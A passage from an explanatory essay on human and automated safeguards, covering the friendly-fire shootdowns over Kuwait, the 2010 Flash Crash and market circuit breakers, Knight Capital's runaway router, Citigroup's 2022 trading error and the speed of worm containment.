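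The Wall Street Journal reported, citing three people familiar with the first reports, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down the three US F-15Es. Many observers had assumed that a ground-based missile battery was responsible. TWZ could not confirm the Journal's report but thought it fitted the damage to one of the jets (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*). AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that sources who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine also pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter, and adds that the pilot may have been responding to Iranian drones. The official wording does not rule out a fighter, because a country's air defences can include fighters as well as ground batteries.

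The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three F-15Es as destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait but does not identify the weapon used. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported in September that the reasons for the misidentification were still not fully public.

The defence analyst Robbin Laird argues in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* that the coalition's members fought from separate national radar pictures, and that the Kuwaiti operators followed their procedures correctly but lacked the shared picture those procedures assumed. That would closely resemble the isolation of the Patriot crew in 2003. However, Laird assumes that operators watching a radar screen made the decision. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown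 Gets Stranger By The Day* concluded from video that the engagement took place within visual range. If so, the pilot could have looked at the aircraft as well as the instruments, and the lack of a shared picture explains less of the mistake.

On 4 December 2026 the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. In a preliminary assessment, CENTCOM gave the cause as "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", and a full investigation is still under way (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). CENTCOM has not attributed this loss or the Kuwaiti one to automation.

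### What a human decision adds

Requiring a person's decision can prevent some mistakes and introduce others. For a friendly aircraft, the probability that the crew fires on it is

*P* = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

where *m* is the probability that the display wrongly shows a threat, *a* is the probability that the person fires when the display is wrong, and *b* is the probability that the person fires when it is right.

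Suppose the display misidentifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000. A fully automatic system would fire on that one. If a person with another source of information catches nine out of ten such errors, and never fires on a correctly identified friend, the rate falls to one in 10,000. A person who sees only the display has little basis for catching any of them, so *a*, the share of display errors the person misses, stays close to 1 and the rate hardly changes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was in this position. The Vincennes falls under *b*, the risk that a person overrides a correct identification. If that happened with one friendly aircraft in 1,000, and the person still caught nine out of ten display errors, the total rate would be about 11 in 10,000, slightly worse than with no person.

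Gettysburg doesn't fit neatly under either term, because "unknown" is a missing answer rather than a wrong one. The crew had to identify the jets themselves, and they relied on their expectation of an attack and their mistaken belief that their own jets had landed. Automation bias describes this poorly, because the computer had not labelled the jets as missiles. The sailors did, however, trust that its IFF and data link would have revealed a friend.

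A human decision is therefore worth most when the person knows something the machine does not. Even without a better sensor, a watch team that knew the plan for the jets' return would have had reason to expect friendly aircraft on that approach, and one that knew about the IFF faults would have given less weight to a missing reply. Extra time helps if the person can use it to get such information, which limits what a guaranteed minimum decision time could achieve. The cruiser had been in radio contact with aircrews that night, and asking the approaching jets directly might have settled their identity. If they had been cruise missiles, asking would have used up seconds the ship needed to defend itself.

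## The 2010 Flash Crash and the rules that halt whole markets

An air defence officer can be asked to approve each shot, but computers on an electronic exchange match orders far too quickly for anyone to approve each trade. On 6 May 2010, in what is now called the Flash Crash, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). In the market where the fall began, it ended when an exchange's computer automatically paused trading for five seconds.

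### Thirteen minutes of selling

Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, in September 2010. It concentrates on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use the E-mini to bet on the whole index, or to protect themselves against a fall, without trading 500 separate shares.

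Fear of a government default in Europe had already made investors cautious. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes the findings, reporting that orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, which press reports named as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion. The company had once sold a similar amount over five hours, partly by hand. This time it left the sale to a program, which finished in about 20 minutes.

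The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however little time had passed:

*S* = 0.09 × *V*

where *S* is the number to sell and *V* is the previous minute's volume. The flaw is that *V* counts trades, and a market can have many trades and few investors willing to keep what they buy. Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold some 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44 while trading nearly 140,000 in total. The extra volume raised the program's target, so it sold faster.

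In the 15 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Those trades alone added 2,430 contracts to the selling required by the 9% formula, about twelve times the traders' net purchases. The E-mini fell 1.7% in those seconds. Orders to buy it had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

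At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), the only place where the E-mini trades, paused it for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains how the safeguard works. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points because too few buyers are waiting, the exchange's computer stops matching orders, though traders can still enter, change and cancel them. Trading then restarts with an auction like the one that opens each day, which sets a single price for the orders collected.

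Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and the price steadied. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. By 3:08 the price was nearly back to where it had been before the fall.

### Why five seconds was enough

Nobody could have worked out in five seconds why the market was falling, and the regulators' staff needed almost five months to do so. The CME could stop trading without knowing the cause because it had decided in advance that a large move with few buyers was reason enough. People had used their judgement when they set the limit, so the computer only had to measure a price on the day.

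The pause also changed how the market matched orders. Before it, each sale went to the highest remaining bidder, so the price fell step by step. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 contracts when buyers want only 200 near the last price. Without a pause, the other 800 sell for whatever anyone will pay. If new orders to buy 300 contracts arrive each second, a five-second pause brings the total to 1,700, enough for every seller. Each firm, or its program, only has to decide what it would pay, without understanding the whole market.

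A trading pause works only if willing buyers exist and arrive in time. They probably did on 6 May, because no news that afternoon justified such a sudden drop. CME Group, the exchange's owner, credited the pause with the rally that followed. It was praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' staff also concluded that a pause can give traders time to reassess and programs time to reset. One episode isn't enough to show whether the price would have recovered without the pause.

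The pause did not protect individual shares, which trade on many exchanges, and the worst disruption to them came after it. Many trading firms' programs had shut down automatically when prices moved too far. Staff then had to decide whether the data were wrong, whether exchanges would cancel trades later, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms switched to manual trading but could cover only a few securities. Others stopped buying altogether. Each firm had good reason to be careful, but so many withdrew at once that almost no buyers were left.

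Sell orders then reached "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers had posted only because they were required to quote something. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. More than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes still sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

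### The dispute over the cause

The staff report treated the fund's sale as the trigger. CME Group objected that the fund made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. Both points can be true, and the fund's sale could still have been the trigger. High-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which increased total sales and made the fund's share look small. By 2:45, investors who meant to keep their positions had sold about 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. The fund made about 35,000 of those sales. If it had sold nothing and everyone else had behaved the same, these investors would have bought more contracts than they sold.

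In an early version of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The version published in 2017 instead emphasises that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. The two findings are compatible. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders tended to buy during seconds when the price rose and sell during seconds when it fell, on ordinary days as well. This pattern does more damage when buyers are scarce. They also found that all the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 however they traded.

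Other researchers disagree even about what the fund's program did. The data firm Nanex argued that the program never submitted orders for immediate execution, but according to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that kind. In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders that he never meant to be filled. Sarao pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, in 2016, but he had also used it on many days when no crash followed. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, said in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", which still fits the evidence best, and the pause worked the same way whoever was to blame.

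### Three tools

US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers, rules that halt all share trading after a large fall, after the crash of 1987. The fall on 6 May did not trigger them, because the first halt required a 10% fall in the Dow. Since 2013 the rules have used the S&P 500 and lower thresholds. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day. The S&P 500 was down more than 8% at its lowest point in the Flash Crash, so today's rules would have stopped all share trading for 15 minutes, just as the E-mini was recovering.

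For single stocks, regulators and exchanges first introduced a five-minute trading halt, triggered when the price moved 10% within five minutes. This halt came only after someone had traded at the bad price. Under its replacement, limit up-limit down, exchanges block trades too far above or below the average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band is 5% either side of that average for large companies and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the large companies' bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

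If a large company's shares have averaged $40.00 over the past five minutes, their lower band is $38.00. Suppose a pension fund's program then sends a huge sell order that fills every buy order down to that price. Under the bands, the rest of the order stays at $38.00, whereas on 6 May it would have gone on to a stub quote at a penny. If buyers take all the shares offered at $38.00 within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, the company's listing exchange pauses the stock for five minutes and reopens it with an auction.

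The bands also move with the average price. If the company has bad news and its shares trade lower for several minutes, the average might fall to $39.00, which puts the lower band at $37.05. The price can therefore fall a long way over an hour without a pause. The bands limit how fast a price moves, so that people and programs elsewhere in the market have time to respond.

Exchanges are preparing for overnight trading, when fewer people are buying and selling. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out their proposal for fixed price bands of 20% between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The exchanges accept that these bands could sometimes keep a stock from reaching its proper price, in which case they could halt trading in it until the night session ends.

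The third tool is cancellation, which corrects the harm afterwards. On the evening of 6 May exchanges cancelled trades more than 60% away from the earlier price and let the rest stand. An investor who sold a $40 share for $15 got the share back, while one who sold at $18 did not. Uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled also drove buyers away. A firm that bought at $15 and resold at $30 during the rebound could see the exchange cancel its purchase but not its sale, and would then owe a share it didn't have.

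The rules of September 2010 therefore fixed the thresholds in advance. For an error in a single stock during the day, an exchange could cancel trades at least 10% away from the reference price for shares up to $25, 5% for those up to $50, and 3% for those above $50. Since 2022, daytime trades inside the price bands have generally stood, so cancellation is mainly a backup for when the bands fail. They failed on 3 June 2024, when a fault in the published bands let Berkshire Hathaway shares worth more than $600,000 each trade at $185.10. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled those trades.

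### How the halts have performed

The price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when the S&P 500 fell about 5% soon after the opening. Exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 securities, many of them exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Dealers keep such a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they couldn't calculate that value while shares in the basket were paused or had not yet opened. Some dealers withdrew, and the funds' prices fell well below the value of their baskets, which triggered more pauses. The exchanges later changed how they calculate the bands at the opening and how paused securities restart.

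The market-wide breaker halted US trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. These were the first such halts since 1997. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, and the S&P 500 still closed 12% lower. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. Its members had helped to write the rules, and nobody can know how the market would have behaved on those days without the halts. However, the index never fell as far as the second threshold of 13%, and trading restarted in an orderly way each time.

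Large falls since then have often stayed below the US thresholds. The S&P 500 lost about 6% on 4 April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, without triggering a halt. Three days later the Osaka Exchange in Japan briefly suspended trading in share index futures. On 20 November 2026 the S&P 500 closed 3.59% lower, about half the fall needed for a halt, amid what one strategist called panic selling (Lichtenberg, 2026, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*).

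South Korea has had far more halts. On 28 July 2026 its exchange first restricted only program trading, using a measure called a sidecar. It then stopped all trading for 20 minutes once the KOSPI, the main share index, had been down more than 8% for over a minute (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). The KOSPI fell more than 8% again the next day, and the exchange halted trading again (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). On 15 October trading stopped on both the KOSPI and the smaller KOSDAQ market (Silva, *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*, 2026). The halt of 6 November began at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the opening, and was the tenth of the year by The Korea Times' count (*Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026).

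Most of these falls had a cause that a 20-minute halt would not remove. Investors doubted that spending on artificial intelligence would continue at the same pace, and two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, make up a large share of the index. A halt can give investors time to read the news, but they may keep selling afterwards. In the Flash Crash, by contrast, the price was wrong and buyers returned once they had the chance.

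### China's breaker and the rush before a halt

China introduced a market-wide breaker on 1 January 2016. On 4 January, the first trading day, the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies fell 5%, which halted trading for 15 minutes. After trading resumed, the loss quickly reached 7%, which closed the market for the day. On 7 January the index hit both limits within half an hour of the opening, and trading between the two halts lasted only a minute or two. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

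The thresholds were very close together. After a 5% fall, an index that began at 100 stands at 95, and a further drop of only 2 points, or 2.1%, takes it to the next threshold.

| Market | First halt | Second threshold | Further fall needed after the first halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 6.5% |
| South Korea | 8%, 20 minutes | 15%, 20 minutes | 7.6% |
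| China, January 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | 7%, rest of the day | 2.1% |

An investor in Shanghai who wanted to sell that day had to do so before the index lost another 2.1%, and every other investor knew this. Economists call the resulting rush to sell the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the limit. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, presents a mathematical model in which a breaker makes prices more volatile as the market nears the threshold and makes the market more likely to reach it.

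Studies of real markets have produced mixed results. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) examined Taiwan, where a stock's price could not move more than 7% in a day. They found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that prices fell faster near the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit triggered a short auction. The US working group also found no significant magnet effect in March 2020.

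The length of the halt may explain much of the difference. Investors have a strong reason to sell if they expect to be locked in until tomorrow, but lose little by waiting if they expect a five-minute auction. China's second threshold triggered a long closure and was only slightly below the first. But the two January days don't show how much of the selling the breaker caused, because Chinese shares were already falling steeply and continued to fall later that month without it.

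### Markets that no one can halt together

A halt also has to cover every place where people trade the same asset. In the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders could move to other exchanges that kept trading. For this reason, CME Group later urged regulators to adopt uniform procedures. The US circuit breakers and price bands now apply to all the exchanges at once.

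No rule halts the whole cryptocurrency market. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices plunged within hours. Many traders had bought with borrowed money. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price falls 10%, so the exchange's computer sells the position shortly before that point. This sale, called a liquidation, lowers the price and can trigger more liquidations. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions, belonging to about 1.6 million traders, in 24 hours.

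Each exchange could have paused its own market, but no regulator or agreement covered them all. A pause at one exchange would not have stopped the general fall. Its customers would have been unable to sell while the price kept falling elsewhere, and they might have faced a worse price when trading resumed. Binance, the largest exchange, afterwards paid about $283 million to customers whose positions it had liquidated after the prices of three tokens on its platform fell far below their prices elsewhere.

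## Knight Capital and the controls inside trading firms

Exchange halts respond to prices, so they may not stop a firm whose program trades far too much at close to normal prices. Regulators therefore also make trading firms limit their own programs. Those limits failed at Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight traded for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

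### An old program on the eighth server

The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. It had written new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, which was due to open on 1 August 2012. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To mark orders for the new code, Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, which had once switched Power Peg on.

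Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it. Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July 2012, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

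At about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff messages that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Staff had almost an hour and a half to prevent the first bad trade, far longer than any of the air defence crews had.

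After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter, so it kept trading for customers whose orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that these orders were complete, but the information never reached the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. That averages about 19,000 trades per customer order and nearly 1,500 trades a second.

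### Forty-five minutes of diagnosis

Senior employees at Knight saw that something was wrong when the market opened, because large positions were building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account mixed positions from several sources, including trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order, so the employees couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The firm's main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them.

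Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They left the router running while they searched for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Restoring the previous version is a common response to a bad software release, but here the previous version contained the fault, so those seven servers began to run Power Peg as well.

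By the time the orders stopped, Knight had an unwanted long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, which would lose money if their prices fell. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, whose shares it had sold without owning and would have to buy back. Its own trading had moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%. The $460 million loss came to about $10 million for each minute the router ran. Investors saved the firm from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

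The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. If the positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million in less than a second. A firm-wide blocking limit would have been higher, but at the same rate the positions would have reached even $100 million in about 40 seconds. Knight knew how to build such a link, because one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits. The people supervising the router were on the loop and had 45 minutes to act, but they spent the time trying to understand the fault. In 2010 the exchange's computer had paused trading in the E-mini without anyone having to understand why the price was falling.

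### The US market access rule

When Knight failed, US law already required automatic limits. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, describes a similar hypothetical accident. A program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice the fault, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

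The rule requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset limit on total credit or capital before those orders reach an exchange. Brokers must do the same with orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they seem to duplicate another order. The rule also stopped some brokers from letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks.

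The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a customer cannot raise them. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that only the broker may adjust them during the day. It also explains that manual checks are enough if a broker on the exchange floor takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it by hand. If any electronic system helps to carry out the trade, the checks must be automatic.

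The rule lets each broker choose its own thresholds and contains no dollar figures. The broker must be able to justify its thresholds and must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify the review.

Knight had checks on orders entering the router but too few on orders leaving it, and none that compared the two. In 2011 its compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October a trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

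Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. When the SEC adopted the rule, it estimated that about 1,375 brokers would together spend some $114 million to build or upgrade the necessary systems, which is a quarter of what Knight lost in one morning.

### Hard blocks and warnings at Citigroup

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading firm had many of the automatic controls that Knight lacked. These controls stopped most, but not all, of a mistaken order. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated and each fined the firm.

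On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for a number of index units, each worth about $7,684. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units, creating orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. The data feed behind it was down, so the software multiplied 58 million by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right, and the trader went ahead.

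A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken nearly 24 minutes. One warning was supposed to flag the value of the whole basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the value could not be found. The trader overrode the warnings without scrolling through them. A final box showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

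The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) distinguishes between the two kinds of control in that list. A soft block is a warning that the trader can override, whereas a hard block stops the order and cannot be overridden by the trader. Citigroup had hard blocks on any single stock order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, and these removed more than half of the basket by value. A hard block on the value of a whole basket would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, but there was none in London.

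| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks when the trader entered the basket | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | about $25 billion |

The surviving orders went to an algorithm that sold them in small pieces over the day. At 9:07, eleven minutes after sending the basket, the trader opened a risk screen for another reason and saw a large and growing short position. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the orders, and the last order stopped at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European stocks had dropped just over 4% from its previous close. The firm lost $48 million. Because the algorithm worked slowly, less than 1% of the value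 sent to it had been sold when the trader noticed the mistake.

The staff who watched for such errors missed this one. The usual monitoring staff were on leave, and a desk that normally dealt with outside clients was covering for them. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none on. Its staff were phoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team sent an email about the orders 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled them.

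The trader had approved the sale three times, by sending the basket, overriding the warnings and confirming the total. Prior approval added little because the trader had made the mistake and expected the figures to be right. A hard block doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, but it has to leave room for large legitimate trades. After the error, Citigroup introduced a limit of $4 billion on baskets in London, nearly 70 times the value of the intended sale. If a trader added an extra zero to the same sale, the limit wouldn't stop the resulting $580 million basket, and the firm might have to rely on its warnings again.

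Firms also need to maintain their limits. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. Staff raised this to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the setting until after the 2022 error. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, covers this problem and mentions making sure that temporary changes are reversed. The PRA, which had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018, fined it £33.9 million, and the FCA fined it a further £27.8 million.

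The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, has since set out what it expects of both kinds of block in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Under the briefing, a limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order. For warnings, ESMA recommends requiring the trader to do something active, such as re-entering the order's details. This might have led Citigroup's trader to notice the wrong field. ESMA also expects firms to compare the running total of small orders with the original order, the check that Power Peg lost in 2005.

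### What it costs to stop

European rules also require a control for when the limits have failed. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. ESMA (2017) called an effective kill function essential, particularly when an algorithm is not behaving as expected.

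At Knight, cancelling the waiting orders would have achieved little unless staff also stopped the router from sending new ones. A full kill switch does both, but it doesn't reverse completed trades. If Knight had stopped trading after five minutes and its positions had grown evenly, it would still have held about $740 million of unwanted positions. At the same rate of loss, unwinding them would have cost about $50 million.

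Stopping a firm's trading when nothing is wrong can also be expensive. Trading firms often hedge, offsetting one position with another so that a general rise or fall in prices doesn't hurt them. The basket that Citigroup's trader meant to sell was a hedge for a client's trade. A firm might buy $100 million of shares and plan to sell index futures of the same value. If someone presses the kill switch when it has sold only $40 million of the futures, $60 million of the shares are unhedged, and a 2% fall in the market will cost the firm $1.2 million. Its customers' orders also go unfilled, and other traders lose a buyer or seller, as they did when many firms withdrew at once in the Flash Crash.

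Staff who suspect a fault therefore have to weigh one cost against another. Stopping at once is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* × *t* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the program is faulty, *L* is the loss per minute if it is, *t* is the number of minutes needed to find the cause, and *C* is the cost of stopping. Knight lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes, or roughly $450 million. Even if halting the router had cost $20 million, it would have been the right decision as soon as staff thought a fault was more than about 4% likely.

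But nobody at Knight knew *L* or *t* that morning, and people who expect to find the cause in the next minute will keep deciding to wait. A firm can avoid this by deciding beforehand what will trigger a halt. It can also lower *C* by stopping only one desk or program, and by letting staff keep making trades that reduce the firm's positions.

### Trading programs that learn

By 2025 limits of this kind were common. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money, and all ten had adequate checks before each trade. Many had placed the checks so that an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm's own gateway. The FCA was less satisfied with testing, which at some firms did not seem to cover a wide enough range of market conditions. Other firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the controls.

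Testing becomes harder when the program is an AI model that keeps changing. ESMA (2026) warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change in a model's behaviour that nobody has tested. It suggests that firms consider new tests whenever they retrain a model, and it expects them to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. RTS 6 does not mention AI, but it still applies to firms that use AI to trade. The EU's AI Act does not currently treat AI trading as high-risk, though the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year.

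According to ESMA, the rules on algorithmic trading also apply when a trader authorises every order, if a computer chose the price, timing or quantity. A firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. A model that changes often may be difficult to explain or retest, but a hard block doesn't require the firm to do either, because it checks the order rather than the program that produced it.

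## Fast cyberattacks and automated response

Shortly before 05:30 GMT on Saturday 25 January 2003, a worm began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. This one, which researchers named Slammer, doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reported in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. It infected at least 75,000 machines. Starting from one machine, that takes just over 16 doublings:

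log₂(75,000) ≈ 16.2, and 16.2 × 8.5 seconds ≈ 138 seconds

If nothing had slowed it, Slammer would have infected all 75,000 machines in under two and a half minutes. The first 1,000 infections would have taken about 85 seconds, and the other 74,000 only 53 seconds more. If the first warning had come at 1,000 infections and someone had taken 45 seconds to respond, like the ship's officer in the earlier example, the worm would have infected about 40,000 machines by then.

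The real outbreak was slower, because the worm's traffic clogged the networks it travelled on. Slides by the same researchers, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, give the 8.5-second doubling time for only about the first 40 seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm reached its full rate of attack in about three minutes and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled every 37 minutes. At that pace it would have taken about ten hours to reach 75,000 machines.

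Slammer's traffic cut whole organisations off from the internet, even though the worm carried no code meant to do damage. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and a 911 emergency centre near Seattle lost its data-entry terminals.

Many administrators blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by human standards. This relieved the congestion but saved almost no machines from infection. They were lucky that the traffic was easy to recognise and that few important services used the same channel. The researchers thought that if the worm had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack.

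### How quickly containment must begin

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to work out how fast a defence would have to be. They first tested two ways of containing a worm modelled on Code Red.

Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from each machine that the defence finds to be infected. If an infected machine infects β others per second, and the defence cuts it off after *R* seconds, it infects β × *R* others in the meantime. The outbreak dies out only if

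β × *R* < 1

Each copy of the simulated worm needed about 20 minutes to find a new victim, and blacklisting worked only if it took less than 20 minutes. If a worm doubles every 8.5 seconds, each copy finds a new victim about every 12 seconds (8.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), so blacklisting would have to cut off each machine within 12 seconds of its infection.

Content filtering blocks the worm's own data wherever it appears, so a single discovery can protect everyone. It contained the simulated worm even when filtering started up to two hours late. To contain a worm a hundred times as aggressive, filtering had to start within two minutes. By the researchers' formula, that faster worm would double about every eight seconds, almost exactly Slammer's pace.

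Detecting the worm, passing on the warning and switching on the filters must all happen within those two minutes. A person can approve a filter in under two minutes, but most of that time would pass before anyone could tell that an outbreak had begun. Moore and colleagues concluded that containment must start automatically.

Even an instant response failed if it left gaps. Filters on the 100 largest networks covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but a worm ten times as aggressive as Code Red still reached 18% of vulnerable machines through the remaining routes, however quickly the filters came on. Stock exchanges had the same problem in 2010, when one slowed trading and orders could move to the others.

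### Blocking, isolating and suspending

Most automated defences today protect a single organisation. Software on the organisation's computers and networks reports events to a central system, which looks for signs of an attack and can respond without waiting for a person.

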